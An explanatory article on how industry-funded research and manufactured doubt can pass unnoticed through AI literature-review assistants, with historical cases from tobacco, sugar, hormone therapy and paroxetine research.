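# Industry-funded research and manufactured doubt as a hazard for AI literature synthesis

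## How AI research assistants read the literature, and where the sponsor drops out of sight

Industry-funded research is paid for by a company, usually because the results bear on a product it sells. Drug makers pay for trials of their own drugs, and food companies pay for nutrition studies. Much of this work is sound, and some of it would not exist without the money. But the company gains more from some results than from others, so journals ask authors to declare who funded a study and any financial ties of their own.

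Many people now encounter this literature through an AI research assistant, a system that uses a language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to generate text) to find, read and summarise research. Some are chatbots with a search function, while others carry out a whole review. Whether users learn who paid for the studies behind an answer depends on what text the system collects and passes to the model.

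### Basic terms

- Conflict of interest: a financial or other tie that could influence how a researcher designs, analyses or reports a study. A cardiologist who tests a heart drug while taking speaking fees from its maker has one, whether or not the fees change anything.
- Sponsorship bias: a systematic tilt of results, conclusions or research questions towards the interests of the funder. It would be present if makers' trials of a drug favoured it more often than equally careful independent trials did.
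- Manufactured doubt: the deliberate use of research and publicity to make a well-supported finding look unsettled. A solvent manufacturer might commission several studies too small to detect harm and then advertise that "the evidence conflicts".
- Ghostwriting: substantial writing of a paper by people who do not appear among its authors, often employees or contractors of the sponsor. A company's contractor drafts a trial report, for instance, and a professor signs it.
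- Spin: reporting that makes a result look more favourable than the data support. A trial finds no effect on survival, and its abstract leads with an improvement in one subgroup.
- Selective publication: publishing studies, or outcomes within them, according to whether the results are welcome. A company completes four trials and sends only the two favourable ones to journals.
- Retraction: a journal's formal withdrawal of a published paper, which remains findable and citable. An editor retracts a paper after learning that its authors invented patients, but the file stays online under a notice.
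- Expression of concern: a journal's public warning that a paper may be unreliable, issued while the facts are still unsettled. An editor might post one when a university opens an investigation into the data.

### Systematic reviews and meta-analyses

Single studies often disagree, so doctors and regulators rely on systematic reviews, which search for all studies on a question by a stated method, appraise them and combine their findings. *Artificial Intelligence Tools for Automating Evidence Synthesis* (Harasgama, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into six steps: searching, screening, extracting data, assessing quality, analysing the data and writing. It cites an estimate that an average review takes about 67 weeks, which is a large part of the appeal of automation.

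Many reviews include a meta-analysis, which pools the results of several studies into one estimate. In the simplest version, reviewers weight each result by one divided by the square of its standard error, a measure of how far chance could have moved the result. Suppose a new migraine drug has two published trials. In one, the drug cut headaches by 2 days a month, with a standard error of 1. In the other, it cut them by 1 day, with a standard error of 0.5. The weights are 1 and 4, so the pooled estimate is (1 × 2 + 4 × 1) / 5, or 1.2 days a month.

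Now suppose the manufacturer also ran a third trial, with a standard error of 0.5, which found no effect, and never published it. Including that trial would lower the estimate to 6/9, or about 0.7 days. Both calculations are correct, but the formula has no term for who funded a trial and cannot correct for one the reviewers never saw.

### One question, step by step

Suppose a neurologist asks an AI research assistant whether a drug reduces the number of headache days. Suppose also that the manufacturer paid for both published trials and that both papers disclose this in a funding statement after the main text, where such statements usually appear. Similarly, a reader who stops at the end of the main text of *Opportunities, challenges and risks of using artificial intelligence for evidence synthesis*, an article in a medical journal, misses the footnotes disclosing that three of its authors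 co-founded makers of review software and that a fourth helps to develop another such product.

To search the literature, the assistant turns the question into queries and runs them against one or more databases. Elicit, a commercial assistant with a workflow for systematic reviews, searches its own collection of 138 million papers, the medical database PubMed and the trial registry ClinicalTrials.gov. It initially gathers up to 1,000 papers. Google's Scholar Labs splits a question into topics, aspects and relationships and searches Google Scholar for each, according to *Eliot* (2026), which describes a tool for exploring research trends.

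A search returns a record for each paper, and until the assistant opens the full text, it has only that record to work from. SciSpace, another commercial assistant, lists the fields of its record in *Papers*: title, abstract, a one-sentence machine-generated summary, authors and their affiliations, journal, citation count and a flag for retraction. The record has no field for funders, conflicts of interest or expressions of concern. The affiliations show a company's involvement when its own employees wrote the paper, but not when it funded a university team to do the work.

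Some databases hold funding data. Université Le Havre's *Entities and Fields Reference by Source* compares eleven open sources and marks five as carrying it, including PubMed and Europe PMC. Semantic Scholar, which has over 200 million papers, is not one of the five. The assistants Consensus, Elicit and Undermind draw largely on open sources such as Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, according to a guide from Singapore Management University's library. Even where a database has funding data, an assistant has to request it and pass it to the model. A list of grants also leaves out other ties, such as an author's consulting fees.

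The system then ranks the papers it has found. *OmniScientist* (2025), a research system that includes an automated literature reviewer, gives titles and abstracts more weight than body text when it scores relevance. Authors can therefore have some influence on a paper's ranking by writing a confident abstract, while a funding statement at the end of the file has very little effect. Ranking can also determine which papers the user reads about. By default, Elicit builds its final report from the 80 papers with the highest screening scores, even if several hundred qualify.

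During **screening**, the assistant decides which papers are eligible. The usual first pass uses only titles and abstracts. *SciLitBench* (2026), a benchmark for automated reviews, tests models with a prompt that contains only the title, the abstract and a question about the paper's topic. Elicit also starts with titles and abstracts, excludes any paper that fails even one criterion, and offers an optional second pass over the full text.

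A few medical journals, including *The Lancet*, print a funding line in the abstract. Most abstracts lack one, so although the neurologist could write a criterion such as "exclude trials paid for by the manufacturer", the model would rarely have the information to apply it at this stage.

**Data extraction.** At this stage the assistant uses the full text, if it can get it. According to SMU Libraries, these tools typically have full text only for open-access papers, although many have added agreements with selected publishers. If one of the two migraine trials is behind a paywall, the assistant may not see its funding statement unless the neurologist uploads the file.

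A reader or tool may have the file and still not look at the statement. Elicit fills in a table with one row per paper and suggests columns based on the research question. A question about headache days calls for columns on dose, duration and outcome. The user can add a "Funding source" column, which is probably the easiest way to see who sponsored each paper, but Elicit's guide to the workflow does not mention funding. *OmniScientist* parses each paper into section headings, abstract, methods and experimental results, which also omits the funder.

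Other systems cut the paper into passages. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) describes one such system, CoSLR, which converts each passage into an embedding, a string of numbers that represents its meaning, and stores it in an index. It converts the user's query in the same way, then retrieves the closest passages and gives them to the model that writes the answer. A sentence like "the manufacturer supported this study" is much closer in meaning to a question about funding than to one about headaches. So when a user asks about headaches, the system may have the disclosure in its index and never show it to the model.

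**Appraisal.** Reviewers next carry out a risk-of-bias assessment, a structured judgement of whether a study's design, conduct or reporting could have distorted its result. For randomised trials, Cochrane, the international organisation that sets much of the standard for medical reviews, recommends a tool called RoB 2. Higgins, Savović and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial*, set out its five domains:

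1. randomisation: whether chance alone decided who got which treatment, and nobody could foresee the next assignment;
2. deviations from the intended treatment: whether patients or carers departed from the plan in ways that could affect the result;
3. missing data: whether the trial lacks outcomes for some participants, and whether that could depend on how they fared;
4. measurement: whether the method suited the outcome, and whether assessors knew who had received what;
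5. selective reporting: whether the authors picked the published figure from several measurements or analyses.

In each domain the reviewer answers a set of factual questions, such as whether the trial concealed the allocation sequence. An algorithm turns the answers into a proposed rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk, which the reviewer can override. The worst domain rating becomes the overall rating. Funding is not a domain, and Higgins and colleagues tell reviewers not to add domains.

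There is a reasonable case for this. Money distorts a result only through things people do, such as choosing the most flattering of several analyses, and reviewers using RoB 2 check for those directly. A manufacturer's trial with sound randomisation, complete follow-up and a plan fixed in advance can deserve a low risk-of-bias rating.

But RoB 2 rates one result from one trial that the reviewers already have, so it does not cover the manufacturer's choice of a weak comparison drug or the unpublished third migraine trial. The Cochrane Handbook covers conflicts of interest in a different chapter, so a human reviewer who follows the whole handbook would still consider them. An assistant that automates only RoB 2's five domains can complete the form without receiving the funding statement. *From review to synthesis*, a methods guide, describes existing software for this step, RobotReviewer, which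 drafts a preliminary appraisal for reviewers to check.

**Written synthesis.** In the last step, the model writes the report. In *Usable Is Not Enough*, it drafts an introduction, methods, analysis and discussion from the retrieved passages, and a researcher has to approve the result. The neurologist will read that the drug reduces headaches by about 1.2 days a month. The report will name the manufacturer as funder only if an earlier step kept that information.

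Elicit's users can open the table and notice that it has no funding column. Chatbot users have fewer chances to notice the omission. *Eliot* points out that answer-oriented assistants can compress retrieval, selection, ranking and synthesis into one generated response.

### How widely researchers use these tools

Counts of the tools vary by source. Harasgama and colleagues searched for evaluations published between January 2021 and February 2025, in health research or transferable to it. They found 222 articles covering 65 AI tools and 25 open-source models or algorithms. Over half of the articles were from 2024. *Study protocol for evaluating automation of systematic review processes* reports that a broader catalogue, the Systematic Review Toolbox, lists 225 software tools, not all of which use AI.

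Surveys suggest that researchers commonly use AI. In a 2025 survey by the publisher Elsevier, 58% of researchers had used AI tools for work, up from 37% a year earlier, and 51% reported using AI for literature reviews (*How AI is transforming researchers' daily work*). In March 2026, the publisher Springer Nature surveyed 10,480 researchers and found that nearly half often used AI to gather information and edit text (*Early-career researchers lead shift towards AI-first discovery in research workflows*, 2026). General-purpose models made up 75.9% of the tools that respondents mentioned.

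Researchers are much less familiar with specialised assistants. The publisher Wiley surveyed 2,430 researchers in August 2025 and found that, on average, only 11% had heard of the specialised research tools it asked about, Research Information reported. People who answer surveys about AI may use it more than their colleagues do, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Still, the typical AI research assistant in 2026 is probably a general chatbot, without Elicit's visible tables and criteria.

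Estimates of AI use in formal systematic reviews vary widely. *Reporting AI-Assisted Methods in PROSPERO-Registered Oncology SLR Protocols* covers cancer reviews in PROSPERO, a public register where reviewers post their plans. Mentions of AI rose from 13 in 2020 to 174 in 2025, about 1% of that year's registrations. Fotovvat, Koutentaki and colleagues, in *Niche or Common Practice?* (2026), put the figure at 79% (19 of 24) for cancer protocols published in the Cochrane Library in 2025.

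The two figures differ mostly because they define AI use differently. Fotovvat and colleagues counted any protocol that named a platform marketed as having AI features, whether or not the reviewers used those features. Nearly all of these protocols named Covidence, which many teams use just to manage records. The PROSPERO figure, by contrast, is probably too low, because teams may adopt tools after writing their plans.

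The tasks reviewers use AI for also differ from those researchers have studied most. Of the 222 articles that Harasgama and colleagues collected, 61.7% dealt with screening titles and abstracts. Bastounis, Lagojda, Sheppard and colleagues (2026), in *Bibliometric, methodological and reporting characteristics of systematic reviews*, sampled 188 published reviews that included a statement about AI use. In 92% of them, the reviewers had used automated tools for writing the manuscript. The sample doesn't show how many reviews use AI without such a statement, but it suggests that models often shape the wording of conclusions, where spin occurs.

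In a joint position, Cochrane and three partner organisations accept AI if humans oversee it and reviewers fully report any use that makes or suggests judgements (Flemyng and colleagues, 2025). Practice falls short of this. Bastounis and colleagues judged that reviewers shared too little about their prompts and how people had checked the output.

### Three separate questions

Suppose a drug has been tested in ten trials, five favourable and five unfavourable, and the manufacturer leaves three of the unfavourable ones unpublished. Five of the seven published trials (71%) then favour the drug, compared with 50% of all ten. This literature is biased whether or not a language model reads it. Finding out whether the literature on a real product is biased takes company documents, trial registries and comparisons between industry-funded and independent studies.

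An AI assistant passes on the bias in industry-funded research if it reports that "five of seven trials found a benefit" without mentioning the funder or the possibility of missing trials, even if it quotes every paper correctly. To detect this, a tester has to know what the assistant left out.

An AI assistant would increase the bias if it cited only the five favourable trials or turned a cautious result into a confident one. To show this, a tester has to compare the assistant's summary with the papers themselves or with a careful human reviewer's summary of them. The tester also has to check whether the errors favour sponsors in particular, because a chatbot that overstates every abstract would fail the comparison even on research that no company had paid for.

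## What company documents show about tobacco and sugar research

Historians can't tell whether a company tried to bias the research on its product without knowing what its managers knew and wanted. Published papers rarely contain that information, but for tobacco and sugar, some of it survives in letters, memos and reports that became public through lawsuits, leaks and university archives.

The tobacco collection is much larger than the sugar collection. The Industry Documents Library at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) hosts 14 million documents created by tobacco companies, and some researchers now search such archives with AI. *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995) introduced an early batch, which came from an anonymous source, from Congress and from the private papers of a former officer of British American Tobacco. The best-known sugar findings rest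 on about 340 documents (1,582 pages) exchanged between the industry and two individuals, according to UCSF's *Sugar papers reveal industry role shifting national heart disease focus* (2016).

### The tobacco industry's research committee

On 15 December 1953, the chief executives of all but one of the major American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. Two studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and the executives feared for their industry, according to PBS's *A Council of War*. With the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, they formed the Tobacco Industry Research Committee.

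The firm's founder, John Hill, had doubts about answering the studies with advertising. In an account on History News Network, the historian Allan Brandt writes that Hill thought the public would see advertising as self-interested, whereas science had a reputation for being disinterested. Hill and his colleagues also thought it shortsighted to attack researchers personally. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* recounts that Hill persuaded the executives to support science and to amplify the scientists who doubted the link.

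In January 1954 the companies announced the committee in "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement in 448 newspapers. Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* lists its four claims about the evidence:

1. research pointed to many possible causes of lung cancer;
2. the authorities did not agree on the cause;
3. there was no proof that smoking was one of the causes;
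4. the statistics could apply equally well to many other aspects of modern life.

The first claim was true, since lung cancer has several causes, but finding another cause, such as asbestos, does not make smoking safer. The third claim depended on what the companies would accept as proof. By late 1953 researchers had published at least five epidemiological investigations (studies of disease patterns in groups of people), according to *The United States Government's Racketeering Lawsuit against the Cigarette Industry* (Gottlieb, Sweda and Guardino, 2005).

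In the transcript that PBS hosts, the companies also said they believed their products were "not injurious to health". Their publicity therefore went well beyond careful half-truths, although they did not need to go that far in much of the research they funded.

The committee became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964, according to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Blowing Smoke*. A 1998 legal settlement required the industry to dissolve the council, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) used the leaked documents to examine how industry lawyers helped select outside research projects. A lawyer defending a company may prefer some projects for reasons that have little to do with their scientific value.

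The most famous document is a 1969 memo from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, which contains the line "doubt is our product". The memo was about advertising, though writers often quote it as a description of the industry's research. According to SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*, its author wanted to add defensive text to cigarette advertisements and hoped that a public controversy would create an opportunity to present "the real facts about smoking and health".

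A 1972 memo is better evidence of an overall strategy. In it, Fred Panzer, a vice president of the industry's lobbying group, the Tobacco Institute, wrote that the industry had relied on a single strategy for nearly twenty years in litigation, politics and public opinion. SourceWatch's *Roper Proposal* quotes him describing it as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it".

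The US Department of Justice sued the tobacco companies in 1999, alleging a fifty-year scheme to defraud the public. Gottlieb and colleagues report that the companies' lawyers replied that the executives at the 1953 meeting had not intended to defraud anyone, and that it was reasonable in the 1960s to say the link remained unproven. In 2006, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled against the companies in a 1,742-page opinion, finding "overwhelming evidence" that they had broken federal racketeering laws, according to California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies*. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reported Philip Morris's response that neither the law nor the trial evidence supported the ruling. An appeals court upheld most of the ruling in 2009.

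### Methods that needed no false data

A company can mislead people with accurate studies by influencing which studies exist and which ones people hear about. The National Academies' *Example of Funder Influence on Health Research* (2023) records several examples from a 2022 workshop, whose speakers included Martin McKee, a professor of public health, and David Michaels, a George Washington University professor who studies corporate disinformation.

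In 1970 Philip Morris bought a German testing institute to look for other causes of the diseases that smoking produces. It made the purchase through a Swiss company to hide its involvement. McKee and his colleagues found records of more than 800 studies of sidestream smoke, the smoke from the burning end of a cigarette, conducted between 1981 and 1989. The institute had 53 publications, and only 16% of them (about eight) mentioned tobacco or related terms, although more than 95% of its work was for Philip Morris or the Swiss company. Its papers covered topics such as green tea as a possible cause of lung cancer. A paper like that can be sound and still help the sponsor by adding to the possible causes of disease other than smoking.

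**Unpublished results.** The institute also ran more than 100 animal studies showing that sidestream smoke was often more toxic than the smoke a smoker inhales, but did not publish them. According to McKee, the results helped the company design later experiments that would produce more favorable results. For instance, a sponsor that has privately found the dose at which animals fall ill could hire an outside laboratory to test a lower one, and the researchers there would honestly report that they saw no harm.

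The tobacco industry shared research selectively with doctors and researchers through a newsletter, *Reports on Tobacco and Health Research*. Michaels cited as examples a story headlined "Lung Cancer Rare in Bald Men" and a report that small babies were less likely to die if their mothers smoked.

A comparison like the one about babies can be numerically correct and still mislead. Smoking makes many otherwise healthy babies small, while nonsmokers' small babies are more often small for other, more dangerous reasons. Smoking therefore looks protective among small babies even though it raises the risk overall. The industry only had to pass on convenient findings like this one, not invent them. Philosophers of science have since simulated this selective sharing.

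Passive smoking was a harder problem for the tobacco industry because nonsmokers had not chosen the risk. McKee said that the industry secretly paid epidemiologists, often without their knowledge, and persuaded them to accept a code of good practice that advised discounting any relative risk below 2. Studies of passive smoking at the time typically found a relative risk of about 1.3, meaning that the rate of disease among exposed people was 1.3 times the rate among unexposed people.

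If the link is causal, the exposure accounts for (relative risk − 1) / relative risk of the cases among exposed people. A relative risk of 1.3 gives 0.3 / 1.3, or about 23%, and a relative risk of 2 gives 50%. Epidemiologists following the code would therefore set aside any exposure responsible for less than half of the cases among exposed people.

The concern behind such a rule is real. People who live with smokers may also eat differently, and a difference of that kind can more easily produce a relative risk of 1.3 than one of 10. But researchers can measure diet, adjust for it and check whether studies in different countries agree, and a fixed cut-off leaves out these steps.

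McKee had published a paper on this question while editing the *European Journal of Public Health*. It compared women married to smokers with women married to nonsmokers, and McKee said nothing was wrong with it. McKee heard only afterwards that the Swedish scientist Ragnar Rylander had undisclosed links to the tobacco industry. Rylander denied them, but the litigation archive contained evidence of large payments. A Swiss court later ruled against Rylander in a libel case Rylander had brought, and noted that on at least one occasion Rylander had altered results after conferring with Philip Morris. Altering results is different from choosing topics, and the paper in McKee's journal did not require altered results.

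Companies can also challenge a study after it appears. Michaels described how consultants obtain the raw data from a study that found harm, change the parameters of the analysis and report no effect. Diesel engine makers did this with US government studies of lung cancer in miners, using a data-access law that Michaels said the tobacco industry had designed. Reanalysis is a normal part of science, so it is hard to object to any single instance.

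### The sugar foundation's review

The sugar industry set up its research programme in 1943, eleven years before the tobacco committee. Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt's *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* (2015) reports that the scientific director of the industry's Sugar Research Foundation later moved to the tobacco committee. Like the committee, the foundation funded research on other topics. Between 1967 and 1970 it contributed $12,000 to a project, funded mostly by chocolate and confectionery makers, that sought a vaccine against tooth decay and enzymes to break up dental plaque. Either would have been useful if it had worked, without requiring anyone to eat less sugar.

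The foundation's best-known project was a review of diet and heart disease by three Harvard nutrition researchers, Robert McGandy, Mark Hegsted and Fredrick Stare. *The New England Journal of Medicine* published it in two parts in 1967. The researchers concluded that there was "no doubt" that the only dietary change needed to prevent coronary heart disease was to eat less cholesterol and replace saturated fat with polyunsaturated fat. They did not disclose that the foundation had paid for the review.

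Cristin Kearns, a researcher at UCSF, discovered the payment in the industry's correspondence. In a 2016 paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Kearns and two colleagues reported that the foundation had set the review's objective, contributed articles for it to cover and received drafts. After seeing a draft, John Hickson, the foundation's vice president of research, assured Hegsted that it was what the foundation had in mind. This shows that the sponsor wanted a particular emphasis and was happy with the result, but not that the authors wrote anything they disbelieved.

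Kearns, Schmidt and Apollonio (2018), in *The sugar industry's influence on policy*, argue that the Harvard authors applied a double standard, judging studies that linked sugar to heart disease too harshly. The foundation's later funding fits this criticism. The Harvard authors had concluded that animal experiments had little value for judging sugar's effect on the heart, yet within a year of publication the foundation was paying for one on that subject.

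### The rat study the foundation stopped funding

Kearns, Apollonio and Glantz (2017), in *Sugar industry sponsorship of germ-free rodent studies linking sucrose to hyperlipidemia*, used internal reports to reconstruct the history of that experiment, which the foundation called Project 259. It grew out of a question that Hickson had raised with Hegsted in 1965, which was scientifically reasonable but awkward for a sugar lobby. Some trials had found that sugar and starch affected blood cholesterol differently, while Hegsted's own trial had found no difference. Hickson wondered whether gut bacteria, which respond differently to the two foods, might explain the conflict.

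W.F.R. Pover, at the University of Birmingham in England, received $29,304 between June 1968 and September 1970 to study it in rats. The plan had two stages:

1. Pover would raise rats in isolators, free of bacteria, feed them a high-sugar diet and measure the triglycerides (a type of fat) in their blood.
2. Pover would then expose the same rats to ordinary bacteria and feed them sugar again. If their triglycerides rose, bacteria had to be part of the way sugar raises blood fat.

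In August 1970 Pover reported that the first stage had worked. Germ-free rats on sugar had much lower triglycerides than rats on a standard feed, with no overlap between the groups. Pover needed about 18 more weeks, about 12 of them after the funding ended. In September Hickson told industry executives that the value of the project was "nil", and the foundation, which had supported the work for 27 months, declined to pay for the extra 12 weeks. Kearns and colleagues could find no published results.

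An earlier finding from the same laboratory may have been more worrying to the industry. Urine from rats on the standard feed contained more of a substance that inhibits beta-glucuronidase, an enzyme that other researchers had associated with bladder cancer, than urine from rats fed sugar. In its report, the foundation called this "one of the first demonstrations of a biological difference" between rats fed sugar and rats fed starch. At the time, evidence that a food caused cancer in animals was grounds under a 1958 law for removing it from the US list of foods recognised as safe. Regulators removed cyclamates, a group of artificial sweeteners, in October 1969 because of bladder tumours in rats.

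The results were weak evidence against sugar. The standard feed contained cereal, soybean, fish and yeast, so it differed from the sugar diet in many ways, and Pover had not yet tested the starch diet. A change in an enzyme inhibitor is also only indirect evidence about tumours. Kearns and colleagues plausibly argue that publication would probably have led regulators to examine sugar as a possible carcinogen, but they cannot say what a finished study would have found.

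The foundation's motive is an inference too. Kearns and colleagues argue that it stopped funding the project because the results threatened its interests, and they see no sign that it doubted the quality of the work. But the project was running late, and Hickson judged it during a strategic review of all the foundation's research. Kearns and colleagues also accept that the reason for non-publication is unclear. Pover may have failed to find other money, or may have finished and had nothing publishable. The reports do establish that the sponsor knew of unwelcome early results, judged the project by its usefulness to the industry and let it end just before the decisive stage.

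### The dispute over the sugar review

When the 2016 paper appeared, UCSF quoted Kearns as saying that the Harvard review had helped shape public opinion and scientists' views on heart disease. Johns and Oppenheimer, two historians of public health, disagreed. Their paper *Was there ever really a "sugar conspiracy"?* (2018) drew on archives and oral history and concluded that there was no "smoking gun", as quoted in the CUNY School of Public Health's *Researchers challenge claims that sugar industry shifted blame to fat* (2018).

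They repeated their reasons in a reply that *Science* printed alongside the letter from Kearns and colleagues. Collaboration between industry and universities was normal in the mid-1960s. The Harvard group had just finished a major study, supported by the dairy industry, that confirmed the group's long-held view that saturated fat was the main dietary risk and sugar mattered little. The researchers had therefore shown they would report findings that were bad for a sponsor, and the sugar industry took an interest in them only afterwards. The American Heart Association had already advised Americans to limit saturated fat, and few scientists had taken up the case against sugar. *Fat, Sugar, Whole Grains and Heart Disease* supports this last point, describing the early evidence against sugar as weak and based mainly on comparisons between countries.

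Normal practice at the time explains why the authors left the funder out. Medical News Today reported that the Sugar Association, the industry's US trade group, said much the same in 2016 but conceded that the foundation should have been more open. Whether or not the omission broke a rule, someone who reads the review today, or gives it to an AI research assistant, still cannot learn from it that the sugar industry funded the work.

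The argument from prior belief is stronger. It counts heavily against the idea that the foundation bought the authors' opinions, but much less against the idea that it chose authors whose opinions it liked. Johns and Oppenheimer themselves say that the group's findings attracted the industry's attention. A sponsor that picks experts this way does not need to change their minds, because it is paying for their existing view to appear at length in a leading journal, with attention to the sponsor's product. Johns and Oppenheimer are right, however, that nobody has shown the review would have read differently without the payment.

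The order of events may also be less straightforward than they suggest. *The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity* reports that Stare was receiving undisclosed money from the sugar industry from 1944. The funded work concerned tooth decay, and the article is part of a heated argument about fluoride, so it only modestly weakens their case. Stare's ties to the industry continued. According to *In defense of sugar*, he became a key member of an advisory council that Amstar, then the largest sugar manufacturer, recruited to help it answer criticism, and the industry later sponsored a purportedly independent series of reviews in 1975.

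Johns and Oppenheimer have the stronger argument about the review's effect. Kearns and colleagues replied that they had never concluded that it "meaningfully shaped the course of dietary science and policy", only that it suggested a long history of industry influence. In response, Johns and Oppenheimer cited the group's remarks to journalists, including that the review helped to "derail the discussion about sugar for decades".

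The larger claim has since appeared in the medical literature. *Re-evaluating Cardiovascular Risk*, a 2026 review, mentions the historians' objection but still asserts that the industry's work with the Harvard group led to dietary guidelines based on skewed data and led directly to the spread of high-sugar, low-fat foods. An AI assistant that summarised this review accurately could still give its user a stronger conclusion than Kearns and colleagues defend.

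### What a reader of the published paper could have detected

McKee pointed out that the usual checklists for appraising studies prompt reviewers to assess only what is in the paper. The table shows how this limit applies to each method.

| Method | Example | Could a reader detect it from the paper alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Funding sound research on other causes | The German institute's papers on topics such as green tea | No. Each paper can be accurate, and the pattern appears only across the sponsor's whole programme. |
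| Hiding the sponsor behind another organisation | Philip Morris's purchase through a Swiss company | No. Even a search for the laboratory's owner could fail. |
| Choosing projects or authors for their likely usefulness | Lawyers' part in selecting tobacco projects | No. Papers do not list the proposals that a sponsor turned down. |
| Leaving results unpublished | More than 100 animal studies of sidestream smoke | No. There is no paper to read. |
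| Ending a study before its decisive stage | Project 259 | No, for the same reason. |
| Sharing convenient independent results | The newsletter for doctors | No. The original paper is honest, and the selection happens later. |
| Commissioning a review | The 1967 heart disease review | Partly. An expert could notice uneven standards by checking the cited studies, but could not see who paid or who read the drafts. |
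| Raising the standard of proof | Discounting relative risks below 2 | Partly. A reader can see and question a stated cut-off, but not who promoted it. |

Disclosure rules have improved since the 1960s, so a reader today would often learn who paid for a commissioned review. The rules help less with the other rows, and they do not reveal ghostwriting that a company conceals.

### Gaps in the documents

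The record on tobacco is extensive because governments and smokers sued the companies and forced them to hand over files. An industry that nobody has sued may have behaved better, or may have kept its files private. Luck can also matter a great deal, as it did with sugar, where Kearns found letters that happened to survive in archives. Kearns and colleagues called these a "narrow window" on the industry, a phrase that Johns and Oppenheimer quoted in response. The European Environment Agency notes that any interest group can sponsor, publish or criticise research, although companies are more likely to have the money for a coordinated effort. Few historians have had comparable access to the files of other groups.

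Even the tobacco archive is incomplete. In 2004 Judge Kessler fined Philip Morris and its parent company $2.75 million for destroying e-mails over at least two years, despite an order to preserve them. The e-mails involved eleven employees in some of the company's most senior positions, including some who worked on scientific affairs, according to Corr (2004), in *Judge Fines Philip Morris $2.75 Million for E-Mail Destruction*. Lawyers and historians then quote the most striking lines from the files that remain.

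The documents are also much better evidence of intent than of effect. Panzer called the industry's strategy "brilliantly conceived", but he worked in public relations and had good reason to rate such work highly. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* states that the industry's disinformation significantly delayed action on the harm from tobacco. That is likely, given the scale and length of the campaign. But historians can't determine from the memos how many people would have stopped smoking earlier without the campaign, because addiction, advertising and tax revenue also helped keep people smoking.

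## Ghostwritten papers on hormone therapy, paroxetine and glyphosate

Much of the research that tobacco and sugar companies funded appeared in journals under its real authors' names. A ghostwritten paper may mislead readers about who wrote it as well as who paid for it.

### How a company produces a ghostwritten paper

Practice varies, but for a drug the steps are roughly these:

1. The company decides which messages it wants in medical journals and plans a set of papers to carry them.
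2. It hires a medical communication company, a firm whose staff write scientific articles for clients.
3. A writer at the firm drafts the paper to the client's instructions. One writer received an outline, references and a list of phrases that the drug company had approved, according to *Medical Ghost-Writing*. Another received instructions on what to play up and what to play down.
4. The company or the firm invites an academic to be the author. The academic may edit the draft heavily, lightly or not at all.
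5. The paper goes to a journal under the academic's name. One writer had orders to open the properties of the Word file and replace the names of company employees with those of the named authors.

*Challenging Medical Ghostwriting in US Courts* lists the beneficiaries of ghostwriting as the company, the writing firm, the academics, their universities, and the journals and their owners. Few of them have a reason to report it.

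Using a professional writer is not in itself ghostwriting, since many researchers do so openly and name the writer and the funder in the paper.

Nobody knows how common ghostwriting is. *Medical Ghost-Writing* cites estimates from 11% to 50% of studies. The known cases came to light through unusual events, such as a whistleblower coming forward, a court order or an academic refusing an invitation to sign. Editors and peer reviewers can rarely detect ghostwriting from a manuscript.

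### Wyeth's articles on hormone therapy

The drug company Wyeth sold Prempro, a pill that combines two hormones, to women going through menopause. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a large American trial, stopped its test of the same combination early because women taking it had more breast cancer, heart disease and strokes. Thousands of women with breast cancer sued Wyeth. In 2009 about 1,500 documents from the lawsuits became public after the journal *PLoS Medicine* and *The New York Times* asked the court to release them.

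Many of the documents concern DesignWrite, a medical communication company that Wyeth hired. Adriane Fugh-Berman, a physician who had been a paid expert witness for the women, analysed the documents in *PLoS Medicine* in 2010. She described dozens of ghostwritten reviews and commentaries that played down the risk of breast cancer, defended unsupported claims that hormone therapy benefits the heart, and promoted unproven uses such as preventing dementia. Others criticised competing treatments.

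Reviews and commentaries suit ghostwriting well because they contain no new data that another researcher could reanalyse, and much of their effect comes from what they emphasise. RoB 2, the tool reviewers use to appraise randomised trials, does not apply to them. An AI research assistant that retrieved one would find an academic's opinion in a medical journal and have few formal grounds for discounting it.

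### Study 329 and paroxetine in adolescents

Paroxetine is an antidepressant that GlaxoSmithKline sold as Paxil. Study 329 was an eight-week trial in which 275 adolescents with major depression took paroxetine, the older antidepressant imipramine, or a placebo, according to Psychiatric News' *Will Paroxetine Controversy Change Clinical Practice?* Martin Keller of Brown University and 21 coauthors published the results in 2001 in the *Journal of the American Academy of Child & Adolescent Psychiatry*, describing paroxetine as "generally well tolerated and effective" for adolescents with major depression.

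GlaxoSmithKline hired a firm called Scientific Therapeutics Information to write the first draft of the Study 329 paper, according to documents described in Gizmodo's *Judge Kills Lawsuit Against Infamous Study That Might Have Increased Teen Suicides*. The firm's writer and Keller contradicted each other about this in sworn testimony. The authors deny that the paper was ghostwritten, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). Evidence that a contractor wrote the first draft wouldn't show how much the authors changed it afterwards.

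The evidence about the paper's conclusion is much better. In 2015 Jon Jureidini and colleagues reanalysed the trial's data in *The BMJ*, under an initiative that republishes misreported trials, and found the drug "ineffective and unsafe" for this age group. According to a summary by George Murgatroyd, a lawyer who has represented families whose children died by suicide after taking the drug, they found that paroxetine worked no better than placebo and that the 2001 paper had obscured suicidal thoughts and behaviour by labelling them "emotional lability".

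GlaxoSmithKline had already agreed in 2012 to pay $3 billion to settle criminal and civil charges, some of them about other matters. Among other things, the US government alleged that the company had helped prepare, publish and distribute a misleading article, the 2001 paper.

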